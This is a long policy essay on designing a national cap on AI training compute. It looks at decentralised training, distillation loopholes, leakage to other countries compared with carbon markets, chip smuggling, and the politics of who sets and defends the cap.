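*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports what it calls the largest decentralised pre-training run so far. The resulting model performed about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. In July, Astral Codex Ten put the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale. Each Covenant contributor was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so the run did not rely on home computers. Pluralis-8B is better evidence of what ordinary machines can do. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors, mostly with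 consumer chips, trained that model in 40 days at 63% of the efficiency of a central cluster of H100s.

In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI expects slow connections to be less of an obstacle than gathering enough machines. It estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home internet links by the simplest method would take 5,000 years. Newer methods require machines to exchange far less data, but they lose efficiency as more machines join. Going from one machine to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and a run across 10,000 might need six times as many FLOP as a central one. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's might reach 3 × 10^27.

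Decentralised runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts they will this decade. A quota shortens that time because it stops licensees' compute from growing. Training Covenant-72B used about 1/2,000 of a licensee's yearly quota in the invented country. At 20-fold growth, a decentralised run would match the quota in about two and a half years, or in under two if the regulator cut the quota each year to a third of its previous level. Decentralised growth may well slow before then, but these networks would still become important sooner under a strict cap than without one.

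The regulator could require whoever coordinates such a network to hold a licence once its runs pass a certain size. Coordinators are easy to find at present because they advertise for contributors. Control of the weights would be a poor test of who needs a licence, since each contributor to Pluralis-8B held only part of the model and nobody had all of it. If a network had no coordinator, the regulator would have nobody to license, though Kryś and colleagues knew of no such network. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes seriously the sceptical view that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

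### How small a cluster the register must cover

The register has to include sites of 5,000 chips, because a developer could split a large training run across many of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s but uses 20 sites of 5,000 each. Even if splitting the run cost 30% more than using a single site, a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford it.

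The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues goes much further and would require registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Each of Covenant's contributors had about 20, so their clusters would have been covered. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends that registration also depend on how much memory a cluster's chips have. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that a memory limit might be enough, and that otherwise governments would have to register even smaller clusters, which would be more intrusive.

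At $30,000 a chip, 16 H100s cost $480,000, so a register with that threshold would include many universities and ordinary businesses. The treaty needs such a low threshold because it bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The invented country permits runs a thousand times larger, so its register could probably start at a few hundred chips, with the power to lower the threshold. Small sites might only have to report their owner, location and main customers.

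Phones and laptops can stay off the register for now. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. If production were on track to roughly double, Plan A would consider redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI, or putting them under a separate cap-and-trade scheme.

### Copying a stronger model

Distillation lets a small training run copy most of a much larger one's capability. Suppose licensee C trains a teacher on 10^27 FLOP and an unlicensed company trains a student on its answers with 3 × 10^25, the same proportion that DistilBERT needed. If the student turned out as well as DistilBERT did, it would be nearly as capable as C's model, but the regulator would have counted only a thirtieth of the compute behind it. DistilBERT is a small model from 2019, so a frontier student may need a larger share of its teacher's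 compute.

The Commission counts the compute that generates a teacher's private answers but not the compute that trained the teacher. That suits a yearly quota, which has already counted the teacher's training, but it causes problems for the lifetime ceiling. If the regulator ignored the teacher's training, a student could gain most of the teacher's abilities and then be trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP more. If it added the teacher's total to the student's, C could not make a small, cheap version of its own model, because the student's total would be 1.03 × 10^27 FLOP, which is over the ceiling.

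As a compromise, the regulator could start the student at the higher of the two totals, then add any later training that doesn't rely on the teacher. C could then sell its small version, but could not use it to start a new count. The regulator would still have to decide when the student's training had stopped relying on the teacher.

None of this would stop an unlicensed company from copying a licensee's model through the licensee's public service. The regulator could make licensees check who their largest customers are and cut off those collecting answers in bulk to train a competing model. That would inconvenience honest customers who send millions of requests, and a company that spread its requests across many small accounts would be harder to notice. The regulator could also test new models and require a licence for the most capable, however little compute they used.

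Erben and his co-authors recommend investigating any model that performs unusually well for the compute its developer declared. Such performance would be a useful warning of distillation, but not proof, because a better algorithm would have the same effect.

A quota would also slow companies that distil frontier models, because they can't distil a model until someone has built it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months and thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models, so slower American development would probably slow Chinese companies too.

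| Gap | Closing rule | Warning sign | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A developer builds one model in stages | Apply the run ceiling to the model's lifetime compute | New training starts from a saved model | Old models have incomplete records |
| Several companies modify a model in turn | Pass the lifetime total on with the model | Many modifications just below the exemption | Anyone can alter a downloaded model privately |
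| A subsidiary or joint venture does the training | Add licensees' stakes together, and test for decisive influence | A new company with large chip contracts and few customers | Influence is a matter of judgement |
| Partners or customers supply AI-generated data | Ban it, or charge allowances for the compute behind it | Large data purchases from a firm that rents many chips | Buyers can't always recognise AI writing |
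| A customer divides a run among cloud companies | Make cloud companies identify customers and report totals | Similar jobs at several providers at once | Providers abroad may not report |
| Many owners pool their machines | License the coordinator and register smaller clusters | Public calls for contributors | A network may have no coordinator |
| A student model copies a stronger one | Give it the teacher's lifetime total, and test capable models whatever their compute | Performance too good for the declared compute | Better algorithms produce the same sign |

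## Training that moves outside the quota regime

The rules for split runs and affiliates apply to compute that a licensee uses or commissions. A national quota can't reach developers in other countries, and some of the training it prevents at home may happen there instead. Carbon markets have often driven less activity elsewhere than economists forecast, but a compute quota would give developers a much stronger reason to move than early carbon prices gave steelmakers. How much training moved would depend mainly on whether developers outside the regime could get the chips.

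### The leakage rate

Economists measure the problem with a ratio:

leakage rate = rise in use outside the regime ÷ fall in use inside it

Suppose a quota makes the five licensees use 2 × 10^27 FLOP less than they otherwise would, and developers elsewhere respond by using 0.5 × 10^27 FLOP more. The leakage rate is 0.5 ÷ 2 = 25%, and worldwide use falls by 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. At a leakage rate of 100%, the quota only moves training elsewhere, and above 100% it increases worldwide use.

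Both changes are measured against what would have happened without the quota, which nobody can observe. If outsiders were going to triple their compute anyway, that growth isn't leakage, though opponents of the quota would probably say it was.

A licensee might train models in another country. The law can prevent most of this by counting a licensee's compute toward its quota wherever it is, but it can't easily stop staff from leaving to found a company abroad. Developers outside the regime could also win customers as licensees' models fell behind, and spend the revenue on training. That would take time, because licensees could keep selling their existing models.

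Leakage probably happens fastest through the chip market. A cut of 2 × 10^27 FLOP frees about 130,000 H100s running at half speed. If developers abroad rented a quarter of them for training, that alone would bring leakage to 25%. Carbon pricing has a similar effect, since lower demand for coal and oil in one country makes them cheaper everywhere else. Licensees would release fewer chips if they could use the freed ones to serve customers.

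Leakage can also be negative. A carbon price may lead a multinational to develop cleaner technology and use it in all its plants, which cuts emissions even where the price doesn't apply. Similarly, if quotas slowed the leading AI developers, developers outside the regime would have less to distil or steal, so their compute could rise while their progress slowed. A regulator would need to track their capabilities as well as their FLOP.

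### What carbon prices did

Leakage forecasts from simulations of climate policy range from below zero to 100%. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) measured what happened at 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014. These companies already had operations abroad, so they should have found it easiest to move production, and 261 of them owned plants in the EU's emissions trading system. If those 261 had moved production out of Europe, the European share of their emissions would have fallen relative to the other companies' share. It didn't, even in the industries the European Commission thought most likely to leave. The results ruled out a leakage rate above 14%, and the regulated companies also cut their emissions outside Europe.

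This method can't detect a European company losing sales to a foreign competitor, and allowances averaged only about €10 a tonne in those years. Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, found leakage once the cap tightened. They used French customs records to compare imports of products the system covers, such as steel and cement, with other imports. They estimate that by 2019 the policy had raised the non-EU share of the average French manufacturer's imports of covered products from 29.7% to 34%. The effect was statistically significant only from 2013.

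Other studies also find some leakage. Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, used data from 140 countries to calculate that trade offset about 13% of the cuts in emissions from cement and steel. Kanzig, Marenz and Olbert, in *Carbon leakage to developing countries*, found that emissions at multinationals' African subsidiaries rose when the multinationals became more exposed to European carbon taxes.

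Emissions caps have shifted more production elsewhere in electricity than in steel, which is harder to move. Several north-eastern American states have capped carbon dioxide from power stations since 2009. *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) found that coal plants inside the scheme generated less and gas plants in surrounding states generated more. Their earlier conference paper, *Beneficial Leakage* (Maniloff and Fell, 2015), estimated that, after allowing for changes in fuel prices, coal plants in the scheme used 10 percentage points less of their capacity, while gas plants used 12 points more in Pennsylvania and 6 points more in Ohio.

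The earlier paper put leakage at a quarter to a third of the apparent cut in emissions. Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022), in *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*, put the rate implied by the published version at about 50%. Total emissions still fell, because the gas plants were cleaner than the coal plants they replaced. Leaked compute would probably bring no similar benefit, because it would go to developers with no licence conditions.

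California tried to prevent leakage by requiring electricity importers to surrender allowances too. Importers could get around this by sending clean power to California and dirty power to other states, without cutting dirty generation. A simulation of the western power grid by Lo Prete and her colleagues gave a leakage rate of 96% for 2013 and 83% for 2016. Their estimates from plant records were too uncertain to settle the matter, ranging from 41% to 218% for 2013 and from 17% to 177% for 2016.

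An AI developer with data centres in two countries could shuffle its work in the same way, serving all its customers from the country with the quota and doing its training in the other. If the quota covered only local sites, recorded training would fall sharply while the company's total stayed the same.

### Why factories leaked less than forecast

Allowances were cheap in the years that most studies cover, and energy is a small part of most manufacturers' costs. Some companies passed the cost of allowances on to customers. A steelworks is also too expensive to abandon over a small difference in costs.

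Free permits probably helped as well, because a company that closed a European plant generally stopped receiving them. But *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk* (Martin, Muûls and colleagues, 2013) found that the EU's rules substantially overcompensated companies for the risk that they would leave, which suggests that many would have stayed with fewer free permits. Marchioro, in *Carbon Permits, Plant Emissions and Industry Dynamics*, notes that much of the evidence comes from 2005 to 2012, when governments gave out too many permits, and argues that the system began to have more effect after 2013. The French import figures fit that timing. Free permits became scarcer at about the same time as the cap tightened, so it is hard to say how much of the earlier restraint on leakage came from free permits and how much from the loose cap.

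Free quotas would do less to keep AI developers at home than free emissions allowances do for steelmakers. A steelmaker that needs more allowances can buy them, so its main concern is cost. Under the invented country's grandfathered quotas, licensee A would get 2 × 10^27 FLOP for free but want to use 8 × 10^27. The shortfall of 6 × 10^27 FLOP would be its reason to leave, and buying every other licensee's quota would cover only half of it.

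A tariff on imports might do more. In Coster and colleagues' simulation, a European carbon price of €100 a tonne cut the emissions behind French manufacturers' inputs by 0.42%. Adding an equal charge on imports reversed the leakage and increased the cut to 3.07%, although prices rose further. The equivalent for AI would be to make foreign developers surrender allowances for the compute used to train any model they sell in the country. The regulator would need honest records from companies it couldn't inspect, and the rule wouldn't cover models that anyone can download for free.

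### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its drafters expected leakage, so they restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Non-members could continue trading if they showed that they were keeping to the same limits. Members also created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, and gave them longer to make it. Every country in the United Nations has since joined.

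The treaty also let a country transfer part of its production limit to another, provided their total production stayed within their combined limit. Producers could then close old plants and concentrate output in fewer places. This concentration was harmless for CFCs, as it is for carbon dioxide, but under a compute cap, transfers could concentrate quota in one country.

CFC smuggling began in the mid-1990s, when rich countries stopped making CFCs but developing countries could still produce them legally. Dealers brought thousands of tonnes a year into the United States and Europe, often labelling new CFCs as recycled ones, which were still legal to trade. Secret production came later. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government acted.

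The scientists found that production by measuring the air, without relying on government reports. Training leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere, so a compute regime would depend much more on controlling chips, its equivalent of the chemical.

### The American limit on chips for each country

The only real attempt to set national limits on compute was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last days in January 2025. It aimed to keep frontier training in the United States and countries it trusted, and to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rule's three tiers of countries.

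| Tier | Countries | Limit on advanced AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | None for companies based in these countries |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | 49,901 H100-equivalents per country for 2025 to 2027 together |
| Third | China, Russia, Iran and others under American arms embargoes | Effectively a ban |

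The rule had generous exceptions. A buyer in a second-tier country could get up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, and these didn't count toward the country's limit. A company that met strict security standards and cut its ties to Chinese suppliers could apply for its own limit, rising from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 320,000 at the end of 2027. American cloud companies could get a general permit to build abroad if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.

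According to CSIS, the aim was to keep the second tier at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at 10^26 FLOP. The basic limit would not have guaranteed this, because a country that put all 49,901 chips into one 90-day run at 40% utilisation could have used about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. In practice, many buyers would have shared the chips.

CSIS also calculates that the limit would shrink from about 50,000 H100s to 13,192 of the newer GB300s. The number of chips falls, but the computing power stays the same. Like any fixed amount of compute, the limit would have become stricter only relative to an advancing frontier.

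The rule antagonised some of America's friends. It put Poland and the Baltic states, which strongly support American security policy, in the second tier, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* points out that the division split the EU's single market. Malaysia's data centres were on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. CSIS warned that countries like these might gradually build AI systems that didn't depend on the United States. The rule also exempted models with freely downloadable weights from its export controls, which gave second-tier developers a reason to release their models openly.

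The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying, so nobody knows how well the limits would have worked. It objected that the rule burdened American companies and insulted countries placed in the second tier. The episode shows that a government can write detailed national chip limits and that its successor can drop them within months.

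### Smuggled chips and newer export rules

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those were all H100s running at half speed, they could do about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, more than twice the equal quota of a licensee in the invented country. This is worse than earlier evidence suggested, since *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that most assessments considered chip smuggling to China relatively small.

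Prosecutors have so far accounted for only a small part of this. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with labels from a made-up company, much as the CFC smugglers had disguised their goods.

Smuggling should increase if a quota makes chips more valuable abroad than at home. Licensees with idle chips would be under pressure to sell them, and old chips pass through resellers who keep poorer records than Nvidia does. A register that tracks each chip until it is destroyed and a resale permit like the one in Plan A would both help.

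American policy has moved towards selling China more chips legally. The January 2026 rules that introduced laboratory checks also let exporters apply to sell the H200 to China, and limited sales of each chip there to half the volume sold to American customers. Like a share cap, that limit rises when American companies buy more. A government that capped its own developers' training while raising exports this way would itself cause leakage.

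China can also make some of its own chips. Rhodium Group cites press reports that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, raised the proportion of usable chips on the line that makes Huawei's AI processors from 20% to 40% in about a year. Foreign companies were still allowed to service some of the machines SMIC depends on.

### How long the United States could slow down alone

Because most AI compute is American, a quota in the United States alone would cover most frontier development. The main objection is that China would overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead of four to eight months would last about a year if the United States halted, because Chinese developers would have less to copy.

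These estimates imply a simple model. Call today's pace of progress 1 in both countries, and let c be the share of Chinese progress that depends on copying American work:

Chinese pace = (1 − c) + c × American pace

If the Americans halt, the Chinese pace falls to 1 − c. A six-month lead then lasts a year if c is one half.

Now suppose a quota slows American developers to a third of their former pace. The Chinese pace falls to two-thirds, so China closes the gap by a third of a month every month, and the lead lasts 18 months. In that time American developers make six months' progress, which leaves them a year behind where they would have been. A halt produces the same year of delay. In this model, the total delay a country can afford before a rival catches up doesn't depend on how strict its quota is:

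total delay = lead ÷ (1 − c)

A looser quota only spreads the delay over a longer period.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on copying | Delay with a 4-month lead | Delay with a 6-month lead | Delay with an 8-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| One quarter | 5 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| One half | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Three quarters | 16 months | 24 months | 32 months |

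Leakage shortens these delays. If freed-up chips let Chinese developers do their own research a fifth faster, a halt with a six-month lead would last 10 months instead of 12. Chinese developers could also keep copying existing American models for a while after the slowdown began, but the calculation does not account for this.

Nobody has measured c. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, slowing the United States might be nearly as effective as a global agreement and much quicker to arrange. But mtslive calls this speculation and notes that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American ones now use. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also describes Chinese researchers as very inventive despite having far less compute.

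The AI Futures Project offers several replies to the fear that slowing down would lose the United States its lead over China. The United States could speed up again if China came close. American companies can't yet keep out a determined government's hackers, so if they race ahead, China might steal their best models soon after they are built. Slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead later. China might also choose to slow down. It already has the world's most extensive AI regulations, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and introduced them without dramatically slowing innovation.

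Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules are too small a burden to decide the race. That is plausible for testing and reporting rules, but the argument has little bearing on a quota that cuts development compute by three-quarters.

A quota in the United States alone would probably gain about a year, and the AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain several years or even decades. Belfield proposes using chips to persuade other countries to join. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would sell advanced chips only to countries whose AI rules an international agency had approved, and not to "compute havens", countries that attract developers by not regulating them. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country couldn't rely on a stockpile for long. Only a few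 governments would have to agree at first, because the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Belfield accepts that this would encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking, and that excluded countries would resent it, as some resent the nuclear treaty. China might see it as hostile, although it would also give China a way to regain access to chips. Plan A is more generous and would give countries outside the two superpowers a large share of the world's compute.

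Giving new members generous quotas on top of the old total can increase total compute. Suppose a country would have trained models with 0.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year outside the regime, and the members persuade it to join by giving it a new quota of 10^27. Total compute rises by 0.5 × 10^27, though all of it is now under licence. To prevent this increase, the existing members would have to cut their own quotas by the same amount.

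## Who sets the cap and what pressure they face

Even if a compute cap withstands smuggling and relocation, it can fail because the people who set it keep raising it. Licensees have strong reasons to ask for a higher cap, and hardly anyone has as strong a reason to refuse. The cap would probably hold best if an expert body proposed the figure, the cap fell automatically unless somebody acted, and raising it took more votes than lowering it. The United States is far from having such a system, and its officials spent 2026 improvising decisions about individual AI models.

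### Why caps drift upwards

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose the invented regulator raised its cap from 50 lots of 10^26 FLOP to 60. Each licensee would get two more lots, together worth nearly $80 million a year. If the extra risk cost the world $10 billion a year in expected harm, that would be about 25 times the companies' total gain, but only $1.25 for each of 8 billion people. Each company could afford to spend millions on lobbyists and economists to support the increase, while each member of the public would have little reason to spend even an afternoon opposing it.

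The companies also know more than the regulator, which has to get most of its evidence from them, and they can tell a minister what a larger run would probably produce. The downsides of a strict cap, such as a cancelled model or a foreign rival's launch, are easy to see, but nobody sees a disaster that the cap prevented. European ministers have given way to similar pressure over fishing quotas and carbon allowances, where each company had much less at stake.

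AI policy already has an example of the pressure a regulator setting a cap could face. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House in May 2026, and that officials considered a government review of up to 90 days before companies could release such models. David Sacks, a technology investor who had been President Trump's AI adviser, joined industry leaders in warning that three months was a very long time in frontier AI. Trump weakened the plan. According to the legal website Lawfare, the order he signed in June made the scheme voluntary and limited government access to at most 30 days before release.

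### When quota holders defend the limit

Once allowances are worth money, some holders may want to keep them scarce. Suppose licensee D has stopped developing models and leases its ten lots to the others each year. With the demand used in earlier examples, giving each of the five licensees one more lot would lower the price by $3 million.

| What the regulator does | D's lots | Price per lot | D's yearly income |
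| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the cap at 50 lots | 10 | $40 million | $400 million |
| Raises it to 60 and shares out the extra lots equally | 12 | $34 million | $408 million |
| Raises it to 60 and auctions the extra lots | 10 | $34 million | $340 million |
| Cuts it to 40 and reduces every share equally | 8 | $46 million | $368 million |

D gains almost nothing from a looser cap if it receives a share of the extra lots, and loses $60 million a year if it doesn't. D would therefore spend money to stop the government from selling new allowances. New York's taxi owners were in this position. The city capped taxi licences in 1937 and issued no more for almost 60 years. By 2013, a licence could sell for over $1 million.

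A safety regulator might welcome D's help in opposing a looser cap. But D would also oppose a tighter cap and resist new licensees, even careful ones. Companies that still build models would have mixed motives, because each wants more compute for itself and less for its competitors.

Critics say the leading companies already want regulation because it would protect them from competition. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic can't afford for AI to stop being an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) argues that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, and start-ups don't.

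How much a compute quota protects incumbents depends mostly on who gets the allowances. A grandfathered quota with no reserve for newcomers would shut them out completely. An auction with a limit on each bidder, or a share cap that restricts the largest developers most, would protect incumbents much less.

### Legislature, ministry or experts

A legislature has the best claim to make such a large decision, and later governments can't quietly undo its laws. But it is slow, and it may write a cap that the regulator has no power to lower, as Congress did for sulphur. Legislators would do better to set the purpose of a compute cap, the range within which it can change, and who can change it.

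A ministry can act within days, but it can loosen the cap just as quickly, and it has to follow the politics of its government. In October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described a new White House task force on "super intelligence" that had to reconcile fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet. In November, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that staff at the government's centre for AI safety had been told to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. The centre would be an obvious source of technical advice on a cap.

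An expert body could set the cap itself, as a committee of the Bank of England has set British interest rates since 1997. The government gives that committee an inflation target, and anyone can check the inflation figures. A compute committee would have no target that could be checked this way. The closest candidate is probably the AI Futures Project's limit on the monthly risk of an AI takeover, but assessors can only estimate that risk.

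Experts can also recommend a cap and leave the decision to ministers. Europe sets its fish catch limits this way, and ministers have often allowed larger catches than scientists advised. Britain's climate law also requires ministers to explain themselves when they reject expert advice.

### Britain's Climate Change Committee

The Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the British government to set a legal limit on national emissions for each five-year period, about 12 years before the period starts. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level. Ministers may choose a different one but must publish their reasons. The committee reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government must reply by 15 October. To change a limit later, ministers must show that circumstances have changed significantly, get the committee's advice and win a vote in Parliament.

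The limits have held up well. Governments of different parties adopted the committee's recommendation, in substance, for each of the first six periods, which run to 2037. Britain met the first three limits, and its emissions from 2018 to 2022 were about 15% below the third, although the pandemic helped. In 2011 the government agreed to the fourth limit only on condition that it be reviewed in 2014. The committee then advised that nothing justified a change, and the government kept the limit.

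Governments have been weaker at delivering the cuts. In 2024 the committee judged that credible plans covered only a third of the cuts Britain needed to reach its 2030 target. The High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans were inadequate. Political support has weakened too. Only a handful of MPs opposed the Act in 2008, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it.

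A compute regulator could copy the duty to explain, but it would need a much faster timetable. If efficiency tripled every year, a FLOP would do about 530,000 times as much after 12 years, so the committee would have to advise every few months and ministers would have to answer within weeks. It would also help if the committee's figure took effect automatically unless ministers overruled it in public, so that they couldn't keep an old cap in place by doing nothing.

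Independent members also need protection from dismissal. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several American commissions that Congress had designed to be independent, including the Federal Trade Commission.

### Rules that bind whoever decides

Legislators could write a schedule of caps into law. Companies could plan around it, and a lobbyist would have to persuade a whole legislature to change it. But the schedule would depend on a forecast of algorithmic progress. Suppose the law cuts the cap by two-thirds every year because legislators expect algorithmic efficiency to triple. If efficiency instead rises tenfold a year, effective compute will be 11 times its starting level after two years. If it rises 1.6-fold, effective compute will fall to 28% of its starting level, and the companies will have a good case for relief.

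An automatic trigger would instead adjust the cap in response to evidence. Europe's carbon reserve changes the supply of allowances by formula, and a compute cap could likewise fall whenever an index of AI capabilities rose faster than planned. But if auditors tested models every three months and each cut took another month to apply, developers could spend up to four months under the old cap. In that time, effective compute would grow by 44% if efficiency tripled each year, and would more than double if efficiency rose tenfold each year.

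Triggers that depend on a milestone may also come too late. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI has fully automated software engineering, developers may have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government may have changed its mind. The project prefers to start early with a mild version, partly because that would set a precedent.

The AI Futures Project also suggests relaxing an American risk limit if China speeds up. This seems reasonable, but it would give lobbyists a number to argue about. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reported that one strong Chinese model had helped the opponents of rules.

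Scheduled reviews let the regulator correct mistakes, but they also let lobbyists plan when to apply pressure. What happens if a review ends in deadlock matters a great deal. Under a sunset clause, the cap would disappear. The law could instead cut the cap by 24% every quarter unless the regulator decided otherwise, which would offset a threefold yearly gain in efficiency.

The law could also make raising the cap harder than lowering it. Suppose a board has seven members and each has a 30% chance of giving in to pressure for a higher cap. If raising it takes four votes, the board gives in 13% of the time. If it takes six, the board gives in about 0.4% of the time. Real members wouldn't decide independently, especially if one government had appointed them all, so the true difference would be smaller.

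A voting rule of this kind does little for a fixed cap, because better algorithms loosen the cap without a vote and opponents of a cut only have to block it. The rule works properly when the cap falls by default, so that anyone who wants more effective compute has to win the larger majority. The cap could then become so strict that the government scraps the whole regime because nobody can win the six votes needed to loosen it. Giving the legislature a way to override the board would make that less likely.

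Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, emergency cuts lapse unless the United States and China both approve them. This protects governments from an official who cuts too readily, but it also lets either government end a cut by doing nothing.

### Plan A's missing procedure

Plan A relies on negotiation between governments. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026, calls the plan half a deal. The plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute and how each could destroy the other's chips, but it barely covers how they would decide what the chips may be used for.

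The critique cites a scenario from Plan A in which a Chinese company finds a promising way, in 2031, for AI models to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other, and eventually both countries ban it. Under the plan, countries would generally ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

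The critic objects that agreements are supposed to limit contests of bargaining power like this one, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures were meant to. A government would hesitate to let its economy depend on a rival's decisions without first knowing how the two would settle disagreements. The critic also sees no reason to expect bargaining power to produce wise decisions, and suspects that the dispute procedure was left out deliberately, because one that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

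Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well. He invited the critic to propose something better. He argued that open research and the mutual threat to chips would be a large improvement on the present, even if governments had to improvise case by case.

The critic answered that the lack of structure would put governments off. A leader would be trading a vague risk from AI for a definite risk from a rival, who might use the threat in an unrelated dispute. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar shows clearly when somebody has launched missiles, whereas a warning about AI would come from a panel of experts who disagree with each other.

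Kokotajlo is probably right that muddling through would be better than no agreement, but governments might still not sign. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial precedent. As a last resort, its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. The vote requires a two-thirds majority, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, and it binds those who voted against. China and the United States are unlikely to agree to let other countries outvote them on AI.

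A yearly cap is easier to agree on than whether to permit a new technique, because it is a single number. Each government could name a figure, and the lower one would apply to both, so neither would have to accept more risk than it chose. If the United States named 6 × 10^27 FLOP and China 4 × 10^27, the cap would be 4 × 10^27. But a country whose economy depended less on AI could name a very low figure to hurt the other, so the treaty would need to limit how far the cap could fall in a year.

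### The politics of 2026

Amodei's September essay followed a warning from an Anthropic researcher who had resigned. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes the essay's three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would work with authoritarian ones where possible. According to ABC News, Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

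In the second step, the companies would help set their own limit. Amodei therefore asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

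Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science council, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" as early as October 2025, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), meaning that it was using fear to get rules that would serve its own interests. In an interview with Bloomberg two days after Amodei's essay appeared, he said that making products safe was a basic duty and that companies shouldn't ask for legal exemptions in return. He accepted independent audits, provided the auditors had no ties to the companies. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that he responded to the call for a slowdown by saying the companies should slow themselves down.

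A company that slowed down alone would achieve little, because the others would keep moving the frontier and take its customers. If they all agreed to slow down, they would invite more antitrust lawsuits. A cap set by law avoids both problems. American courts generally let competitors lobby jointly for a law, even one that would restrict competition, and obeying such a law isn't a conspiracy.

Sacks still has a point about motives, since a slowdown that froze today's positions would suit the leaders. But his own side has interests too, and he has backed a campaign operation of more than $100 million to punish candidates who favour tougher regulation. The publication Transformer judged that the industry's groups did poorly in November's elections and that pro-safety groups did well.

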